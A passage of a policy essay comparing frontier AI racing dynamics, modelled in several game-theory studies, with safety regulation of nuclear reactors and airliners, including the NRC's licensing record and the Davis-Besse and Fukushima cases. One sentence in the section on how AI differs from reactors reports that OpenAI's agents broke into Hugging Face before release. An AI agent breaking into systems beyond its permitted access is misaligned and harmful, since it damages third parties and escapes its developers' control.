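Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for first place and how much from developers ignoring one another's losses. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from the common rule. If instead each developer counted in full the danger that its research added, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would provide only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The contest's share depends on which problem is removed first, because each makes the other worse. Averaged over the two orders, it is 65%.

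In the model, more competitors also mean a faster race. When there are two developers, they put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. When there are four or five, they put in 95%, the most they can, and the risk is 81%.

Developers could reach the coordinated pace without limits on anyone's research if they all immediately published everything they learned about making models more capable. None could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, developers would withhold some findings or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish.

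Gan uses this model to argue that the White House accord leaves its signers with as much reason to speed up as before. The accord's audits could make developers do more for safety, but the requirement to spend 25% on safety gives some idea of how much that could achieve without a limit on pace. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

All these figures rest on assumptions. The 75% risk and the 18-month race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend 50% on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it cannot show that competition is this strong.

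If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for an average of 44% of the improvement, so developers' disregard for one another's losses matters more. If the starting risk is below about 12%, or the race takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50% the developers' best choice. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

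The most important assumption for policy is that safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not, a slower developer would just spend longer with dangerous models, and Gan finds that even a common rule would not slow the race. A pace limit therefore helps only if people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer.

### One developer slowing down alone

In Gan's model, a single developer that adopts the coordinated pace achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Its two rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power because they have one fewer serious competitor, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If the single developer makes a milder cut, to 10% of its computing power, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three make that cut. If the prize is small relative to the rest of a company's value, rivals may instead speed up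 when another developer slows slightly.

In a small real example, Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

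The delay did not bind Anthropic's rivals, so it probably slowed the field much less than it slowed Anthropic. This is a bad trade for a company trying to slow the race by itself, which illustrates why Anthropic wants its rivals to be bound too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called the essay in which Amodei announced the delay a step in the right direction, but not far enough.

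But slowing the field was not the main purpose of the delay. If the next model is harder to steal or behaves better, the public benefits even if competing models come out no later than they would have otherwise. Anthropic has made other sacrifices. It is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, as RogerDearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post.

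Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also said companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls and should use the extra time to build them.

Lifland goes much further, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. This is consistent with Gan's estimate of 69 months but does not independently support it, because Gan took his main inputs from the AI Futures Project.

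### Whether developers could hold back without a law

A shared danger might also restrain developers without any regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

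If the danger is low, both firms race and earn more than they would by keeping to the pace of safety research. They would have no reason to ask for a rule, although the public might want one. If the danger is high enough, both can hold back without a law, and a race in which neither ever slows down cannot last, because the leader would gain from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slowed.

Between these levels, either outcome can last, because each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to hold back. Both firms prefer that both hold back, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slowed while its rival kept racing earned 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by continuing to race.

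A common rule can work more easily in this middle range than in the game with 50 and 80, where each firm always gained by being fast and the penalty had to be large enough to cancel that gain. In the middle range, a firm that trusts its rival to hold back has no wish to race, so a rule might need only to create that trust. A credible agreement between the firms might be enough.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, which AI developers can do by using a new model internally before they release it. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and progress stays hidden for six months, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of danger, cooperation survives only if the period of secrecy is short enough. They suggest that evaluators working inside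 companies could help by shortening it.

Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% if nobody knows and 83% if everybody does. Their teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does later, so learning that a rival is close only tempts a team to cut its safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and retaliate, which seems closer to AI, where companies release new models every few months. Still, evaluators could reduce the temptation by reporting whether a company had kept to the agreed pace, without telling its rivals how good its models were.

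In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race to deploy however large the catastrophe would be, whereas in some other models a large enough danger restrains them. A firm gains little by waiting, because it may then come second and would still suffer any catastrophe its rival caused. Developers' fear of disaster may therefore be a weak substitute for a law, particularly if the first to finish gains a great deal.

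### Effort moves to what the rule leaves out

Even a well-enforced rule covers only some of what developers do. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, of whom 50 test new models and 50 monitor its AI agents. A law then requires tests that take 80 people. The developer can hire 30 more people, or it can move 30 from monitoring at no extra cost. If its rivals move staff, a developer that hires has to pay 30 salaries that they don't, so competition now reduces monitoring instead of testing.

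In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general-purpose model, another adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and the two share the revenue. A weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than having no standard would.

In a simple version of their model, each unit of safety in the product brings in $4 million, which the two companies split equally. A company's cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of units it adds, so one unit costs $1 million and two cost $4 million. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of $3 million.

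Now the law requires the second company to sell a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. The first company can add no safety of its own, because it knows the second must make up the whole amount. The law therefore lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.8, raises the first company's profit to $3.6 million, and reduces the second company's to $0.36 million.

A stronger law that binds both companies has a better result. If the first company must add at least 1.2 units of safety and the final product must reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 and earns $3.36 million. Both earn more than they would with no law, because each benefits from safety work that the other would not have done voluntarily. Laufer and colleagues describe this kind of regulation as a way for the companies to commit themselves. The result is a reason to be wary of regulating only the businesses that use AI and not the developers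 of general-purpose models.

Limits on the pace of AI development also leave developers ways to keep advancing. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to test Amodei's proposed wait before developers use a new model to build the next one. They found that the 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. A cap on the computing power for a single training run would have a similar weakness, since developers could still compete by finding more efficient methods or training several smaller models.

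## Nuclear licensing: safety, competition and the independence of the regulator

In the formal models, a rule works best when the regulator can stop a firm from profiting from a violation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has that power over nuclear plants. Federal law forbids anyone from building or running a commercial reactor without the NRC's approval, and the NRC can shut down a plant that is already running.

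### How a reactor gets its licence

Nearly all of today's American reactors went through two separate approvals, one to build and one to operate, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains. The steps are as follows:

1. The company applies for a construction permit. It gives the NRC a preliminary safety analysis of the design, a report on the environmental effects, and financial information.
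2. NRC staff check whether the application gives "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, reviews it separately.
3. The NRC holds a public hearing, which the law requires before it can issue the permit. Opponents can contest particular points.
4. The company builds the plant under inspection. It may not run the reactor yet.
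5. The company applies for an operating licence, with its final design and its plans for running the plant and handling emergencies. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again.

A company that needs separate licences to build and operate a plant can spend billions of dollars on construction before learning whether it may open the plant. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which grants both approvals before construction. The company must still show that the finished plant passes a list of inspections and tests before loading fuel. It can save time by choosing a design that the NRC has already certified or a site that the NRC has already approved.

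Oversight continues for as long as the plant runs. NRC resident inspectors work full-time at each site and can enter the control room unannounced. Specialists also visit to examine particular systems. Plants with poor results get more inspections, and the NRC can also fine the owner or order a shutdown. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed shut for about two years.

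A company would gain nothing by running a reactor without a licence, because it couldn't sell the electricity. A reactor is too big to hide, and the government also controls who may have the fuel. Licensing therefore removes the reward for skipping the visible safety steps. But an owner can still save money in ways that inspectors may not notice, such as by putting off maintenance. Preventing this depends on how good the inspectors are and whether their superiors back them.

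### Safety when plants began to compete

For decades, most reactors in the United States belonged to utilities with a local monopoly, and state officials set prices that covered the utility's approved costs plus a return on its investment. If a new safety system cost $50 million, customers would normally pay for it, and no rival could undercut the utility by leaving it out. The safety record of those years is therefore not evidence that licensing protects safety from competition.

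That changed in the late 1990s, when many states opened electricity generation to competition. Utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, whose revenue depended on wholesale electricity prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would ignore safety, while others expected them to manage the plants better. The NRC regulated the sold plants and the unsold ones alike.

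In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used this split to test how competition affected safety. She compared the change in safety at the sold plants with the change over the same period at the plants that utilities kept, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency shutdowns fell from 2 a year to 1 at the sold plants and from 2 to 1.4 at the others. Only the extra fall of 0.4 would count as an effect of the sale, since the whole industry was improving. Using several measures, Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the sold plants also generated more electricity.

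*Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) attributes this to managers in a competitive market having their own reasons to avoid incidents. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day. When it shuts down unexpectedly, an independent owner loses that income but still pays most of the reactor's costs. A utility with regulated prices could often pass much of the loss on to its customers.

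The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and without 2008 and 2009 it was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it had got worse, which matters more for the developers' argument.

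That is encouraging, but the study mostly measures small failures. If the chance of a severe accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, the 48 reactors would have about a 5% chance of at least one in ten years. If competition doubled the risk, that chance would rise to about 9%, and ten years without an accident would still be by far the most likely result. Hausman's study could therefore miss a doubling of the risk the public cares about most.

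The study also cannot show how much the NRC contributed to the improvement, because it had no group of plants that competed without a regulator. Some of the improvement may come from the new owners' experience rather than their exposure to the market. Many bought several plants, while few utilities had owned more than one or two, so a buyer could apply what it learned at one reactor to the next.

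The kind of competition matters too. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner normally runs it as much as possible and sells all the electricity at the market price. An owner that spends more on maintenance than a rival earns a little less than the rival but doesn't lose its customers. There is also no reward for finishing first. Hausman's evidence comes from a market where the competitive cost of safety was probably small and an accident or a shutdown cost the owner a great deal.

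### When the regulator gave way

Licensing protects the public only if the regulator is willing to refuse licenses. The first American nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had a reason not to refuse them, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to encourage a private nuclear industry as well as protect the public from that industry's hazards.

The conflict appeared within two years, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, later called Fermi 1, near Detroit in 1956. The AEC's safety advisers reported that there was not yet enough evidence that it could run there without danger to the public. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway and withheld the advisers' report from the public. In 1957 Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body and required it to review applications and make its reports public.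 *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) includes the dispute in its history of the committee. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Congress ended the double role with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over the development of nuclear power.

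A regulator with no duty to promote an industry can still worry about what its decisions cost the companies it regulates. In 2001 the NRC was concerned about cracks in the tubes that pass through the lids of some reactors, and it prepared an order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by December 31 for an inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16, 2002, according to an account published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

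In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the highly pressurized water inside. Congress's audit office, the GAO, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

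The NRC's inspector general concluded that senior safety officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reports that FirstEnergy had told the NRC that closing early could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio. The inspector general found that NRC staff had considered the financial impact on the company while reviewing the danger. The commissioners rejected the report in January 2003, calling it "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and arguing that it was unfair to hold the draft order against the staff who wrote it when the order had become unnecessary (NRC, 2003). Richard Meserve, who co-wrote the 2026 history of the advisory committee, chaired the NRC at the time.

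Whichever side is right about the staff's motives, the NRC had the legal power to close the plant and had drafted an order to do so, yet the plant kept running with a lid close to failing. FirstEnergy gained 47 days of operation but did not profit in the end. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, at a cost of roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement power, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million after acknowledging that employees had misled the NRC. The risk of losses that large should have discouraged waiting, but it could only deter managers who thought something might be badly wrong with the lid.

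On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out most of its electricity, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. In its July 2012 report, the inquiry described the disaster as man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

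The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The inquiry found that the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami rising above the level of the site could cut off all power at the plant. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and the agency did not require it to. In the early 1990s, another government safety body had considered whether plants should be ready for a long loss of power, and had asked the power companies to supply the reasons why they need not be. The inquiry called the relationship between the regulators and the companies a typical case of regulatory capture.

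TEPCO was a regional utility with regulated prices and little competition, so it wasn't trying to keep up with careless rivals. According to the inquiry, it resisted new requirements because they could interrupt plant operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Japanese utilities already had common rules, but the rules were too weak. Fukushima is therefore a warning about the second reason firms underspend on safety, the harm that falls on outsiders. Removing the competitive cost of safety doesn't address that harm unless someone independent of the firms sets the standard.

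### Inspection by other operators

The American industry also polices itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The power companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In that accident, a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Much the same had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, with no serious damage, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not been told the lesson. Passing on such lessons became one of INPO's main jobs.

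INPO also inspects every plant about once every two years. Its teams include experienced staff from other power companies, who watch the operators at work and compare it with the best practice elsewhere. Each plant gets a grade. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it tells the chief executives how their plants compare when they meet each year, so those with badly run plants have to face their peers. Their companies also pay more for insurance, because the industry's insurer takes the grades into account in setting premiums.

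The others care because they would share the damage from an accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, every nuclear company faced new requirements and a frightened public, including companies that had done nothing wrong. If an accident costs more than the plant's private insurance will cover, American law also requires the owners of every other reactor to contribute. The limit is more than $150 million per reactor.

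INPO can't close a plant, however. Rees recounts that it criticised the management at Peach Bottom for years and got little response. After the NRC shut the plant in 1987, INPO wrote to the owner's board blaming the company's leadership, and the top executives soon left. Its criticism carried much more weight once the plant was closed and the owner needed the NRC's permission to reopen it.

Under the White House accord, each AI company's auditors report only to its own board. Peer inspection would add scrutiny by other companies. But when INPO began, a power company in Ohio did not compete for customers with one in Pennsylvania, so its engineers could explain their methods without losing business. Google's engineers would learn valuable secrets if they spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI, so AI developers would probably need inspectors who do not work for a competitor. Developers could share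 warnings about accidents more easily.

### What licensing costs, and whether it suppressed the industry

The NRC charges applicants for the hours its staff spend on an application. The hours for past reviews come from NRC records, and the last column of the table shows what the average number of hours would cost at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour.

| Type of review | Average staff hours | Lowest and highest | Cost of the average |
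|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 29,104 | 14,626 to 64,940 | $9 million |
| Combined licence | 89,261 | 44,269 to 178,160 | $28 million |
| Design certification | 179,395 | 108,000 to 257,104 | $57 million |

Outside contractors added an average of $5 million to the cost of a combined licence. The applicant's own work can cost far more than the fees. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing the information for its design certification, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. NRC staff time for even the longest review in the table would have cost about $82 million. NuScale would have needed to spend some of this money to develop a safe reactor anyway, so its total overstates the cost of regulation.

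The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that promotes new nuclear power, cited NRC estimates that a combined licence for a new design takes three to four years and the two-step route six to seven. It argued that makers of small advanced reactors needed reviews of one to three years, because longer ones would deter investors and customers.

President Trump went much further in May 2025, when he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order states that companies completed 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. It attributes this to the NRC's attempts to protect Americans from the remotest risks without regard to the drawbacks, and adds that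 charging by the hour rewards the NRC for being slow.

A shortage of licences can't explain most of the gap in recent decades. Since the mid-1990s the NRC has completed reviews of combined licences for 14 new reactors. Companies finished two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, abandoned two in South Carolina partway through construction, and never started building the other ten. The Vogtle pair cost more than $30 billion, about a thousand times the average NRC bill for a combined licence. Demand for new reactors had also collapsed before 1978, after growth in electricity use slowed in the mid-1970s and utilities began to cancel orders.

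NuScale's first planned power plant is a more recent example. The NRC had certified an earlier version of the company's reactor but had not yet approved the larger version the plant would have used. However, the project ended in November 2023 for commercial reasons. Utility Dive reported that the target price of the plant's electricity had risen towards $90 per megawatt-hour and that too few local utilities wanted to buy it.

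Critics of the NRC can reply that regulation is part of why reactors are so expensive. Safety rules affect the thickness of the concrete and the paperwork required for every valve, and a change that the NRC demands halfway through construction can leave thousands of workers idle. The licence fee does not reflect these costs, or the companies that never applied because they expected a long review. Nobody can say exactly how many reactors the United States would have built under lighter rules, but regulation was probably a serious burden, along with poor project management, expensive borrowing and cheap natural gas.

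Gas and coal plants compete with reactors but need no licence from the NRC. A strict rule can therefore be fair to every nuclear company and still move customers to a different source of power, which may be more dangerous. Executive Order 14300 says that pollution from other forms of energy also harms health. Similarly, if uniform AI rules delayed a useful medical model by a year at every company, no developer would lose ground to another, but patients would have to wait.

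### What has changed since May 2025

The executive order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any application to build and run a new reactor. It called for staff cuts, though the teams that license new reactors could grow, and for reducing the advisory committee to the legal minimum. It also ordered a complete revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due by late November 2026. The NRC must now weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with safety.

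In the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, Congress had already told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

Licensing has become faster. TerraPower, which is building an advanced reactor in Wyoming, received its construction permit in March 2026 after 18 months, instead of the 27 the NRC had planned, according to *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald, 2026). Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, credits ordinary measures such as disciplined project management and clear communication. But TerraPower still needs a second approval, an operating licence. The NRC has also cut its hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants by more than half.

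Several rule changes followed in the autumn of 2026:

- In October the NRC allowed companies to support an application with test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial reactor differs from the test reactor.
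- Another October rule set schedules for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. Such hearings often took years. Most should now take about a year and the simplest about six months, partly because they will run alongside the staff's review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026).
- In November the NRC announced that the advisory committee would concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported. This may save little time. Ponangi and Meserve's research found that the committee's past reviews took 3 to 11 percent of the time needed to license a new reactor.

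The largest changes, to the main rules on reactor licensing and radiation, are late. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave their expected date as February 2027. Under the current radiation rules, operators must keep exposure as low as they reasonably can, even when it is already below the legal limit. The NRC has proposed dropping that duty and relying on fixed thresholds. A letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), supported a more efficient regulator but questioned whether the NRC had studied how all the changes together would affect safety. According to the letter, 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents were under revision.

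The dispute over independence is about who makes the NRC's final decisions. A separate order from February 2025 requires the NRC to send its significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. In *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, Murphy (2026) quotes the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, which wrote that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other agencies do, but makes its own regulatory decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it.

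Greenwald wants faster licensing but argues that only technical experts should write and review the rules, because the industry needs a regulator that the public and foreign buyers trust. White House review can also be slow. By September 2026, one minor NRC rule on credit ratings had been under review there for 358 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

It is too early to say whether any of this has made reactors less safe. The most important rules are not in force, and a change in the risk of a severe accident could go undetected for decades. But the NRC again has to consider the benefits of nuclear power when it decides what is safe, as the AEC had to, and it answers to an administration that wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. This gives a careful AI developer reason to doubt how long a common rule would last, because a new president could relax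 a strict standard for everybody a few years after the company has spent heavily to meet it.

### Where AI differs from a reactor

The nuclear system depends on a clear moment when the danger begins. A reactor can't melt down until it is fuelled, so the NRC can let a company build for years and still decide in time whether it may operate. An AI model can cause harm before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent that. To copy the nuclear approach, a regulator would also have to approve large training runs or internal use, which would intrude much further into a company's research.

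NRC staff also understand reactors well enough to calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pump fails, so they can turn a phrase like "adequate protection" into requirements for pumps, valves and concrete. Nobody understands AI models that well yet. An AI regulator could demand tests, but passing them would be weaker evidence that a model was safe.

Licensing delays would also matter more for AI than for nuclear power. An 18-month review is fast for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but an AI model held back that long would probably be obsolete by its release, because the leading American AI companies are only months apart. If every developer had to wait as long, none would fall behind the others, but the licence would severely limit the pace of development, whether or not lawmakers had intended it to.

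The reward for cutting corners is probably larger in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor owner that skimps on maintenance can't take over the electricity market, because its plant's output is limited. An AI developer with a better model can serve customers worldwide within days and use the model to help build the next one. The NRC's record since the 1990s shows that plants under a strong regulator can compete without an obvious loss of safety, but its inspectors have never had to restrain companies with that much to gain from being first.

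## Aircraft certification: safety, competition and delegated oversight

Aircraft makers have more to gain from beating a rival than reactor owners do. An airline that switches from Boeing to Airbus may stay with Airbus for decades, because its pilots and mechanics will be trained on Airbus planes. Yet both companies must meet much the same safety rules before they can deliver an airliner. Aviation is therefore a harder test of a common rule than nuclear power is. It is also an early case of companies asking for regulation.

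### Why aviation companies wanted a law

For two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight, no federal law stopped an American from building a plane and selling rides in it. That changed on May 20, 1926, when President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act. People with commercial interests in air transport had pushed the government to set safety standards, according to *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Industry leaders believed that the airplane "could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action" (FAA, 2012).

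Today's AI developers mostly want regulation to protect them from careless rivals, whereas the aviation leaders wanted it to enlarge their market. These reasons overlap if one operator's crash frightens passengers away from all the others. Nuclear companies later began inspecting each other for roughly the same reason. But a company can want regulation to increase public confidence even if safety doesn't put it at a competitive disadvantage.

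The companies got more than safety rules. Congress instructed the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, and also to foster air commerce, establish airways and run navigation aids, which the airlines would otherwise have had to pay for or do without. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had campaigned for federal safety regulation, became the first official in charge of it that August, according to the FAA. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's main duties only in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. It had separated regulation from promotion in nuclear power more than 20 years earlier.

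### How an airliner gets its certificates

An American airliner now needs approval for its design, its factory and each individual aircraft:

1. The manufacturer applies to the FAA, and they settle which rules the design must meet. These rules, called the certification basis, are normally the ones in force on the date of the application, plus special conditions for any features that the rules did not foresee. A new version of an old design can keep some older requirements, for instance where meeting the newer ones would be impractical.
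2. They agree on how the manufacturer will demonstrate that it meets each rule. The FAA decides which of the results to check itself.
3. The manufacturer analyses and tests the design on the ground and in the air. Its engineers estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.
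4. If the FAA finds that the design meets the rules, it issues a type certificate, or amends the existing one for a new version.
5. The FAA separately approves the manufacturer's production system, which has to ensure that every plane matches the certified design.
6. Each plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it.
7. Once the planes are in service, the FAA can order airlines to inspect or repair them, or ground the whole fleet.

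A manufacturer would gain nothing by skipping certification. But the FAA does not have enough staff to check everything, and for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do some of the checking. Regulators in other countries do the same. In 2005 the FAA created a programme under which it authorises a manufacturer to run a unit of its own employees who check designs on the agency's behalf. In many cases these employees do more than 90% of the certification work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical ones.

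Delegation gives the regulator access to people who know the aircraft better than any official could, but those people depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

### Airlines after they began competing on price

Until 1978, a federal board set American airlines' fares and decided which routes each could fly. Congress then let airlines compete on both, but the FAA's safety rules stayed in force. Many people still feared that safety would suffer. Rose, an economist at MIT, noted in a review of the research that economists had argued airlines competed on service because they could not compete on price. Once they could compete on price, service got worse in some ways that passengers noticed, and safety is harder for passengers to see.

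Fatal airline accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year before deregulation to 3.8 after it, and passenger deaths fell from 168.2 a year to 121.9. These figures come from *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

These figures do not show that competition made flying safer, because accident rates were falling long before 1978 as jets replaced propeller planes and air traffic control improved. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, estimated that the accident rate fell by about 7% a year between 1957 and 1986, after allowing for other differences between airlines. That pace would halve the rate in ten years without any change in the law. A better test of competition's effect is whether the improvement stopped or reversed after 1978, and Rose's data showed no increase in accident risk.

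Rose mainly studied whether airlines become less safe when they are short of money. She compared the accidents of each of 35 large American airlines with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of an accident could not have caused the low profit. She counted any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft as an accident.

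An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. The link is therefore unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were better at both profits and safety.

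The link was strongest for the smaller airlines, those with fewer than 75,000 flights a year. The same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20% fewer accidents among them. Rose found no clear effect for the six largest airlines, which included American, Delta and United. The difference between small and large airlines in the accident data could have been due to chance, but it was much clearer in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Those reports are less reliable because airlines decide what to report.

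Rose suggested that the FAA might supervise the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines might find it easier to raise money in a bad year. If the first explanation is right, a common rule protects safety best where inspectors pay the most attention, and financial pressure still affects whatever the inspectors leave to the company.

However, a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. The riskiest airlines may therefore be those close to their profit targets, which a small saving on safety could help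 them meet, rather than those losing money heavily.

Passengers probably do little to enforce safety. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, concluded that mainstream airlines differ little in safety and rarely compete on it openly because of market failures. An airline that spends more on maintenance therefore has trouble charging higher fares, which is a simple case of the competitive cost of safety. Even so, accident rates kept falling under a common rule through years of price wars and bankruptcies.

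This is good evidence for a common rule, but it comes from aircraft operators, which mostly buy technology that a regulator has already approved. An airline gains little by being the first to fly it. Frontier AI developers are more like aircraft manufacturers.

### Why Boeing hurried the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that would burn up to 15% less fuel. Boeing sold the competing 737 and was considering replacing it with an entirely new plane. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that customers could not see why an existing plane with new engines made sense.

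That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that American was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing changed its mind. In July American ordered 260 Airbus planes and promised to buy 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet formally launched. One analyst estimated that the new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, against $10 billion for a new plane.

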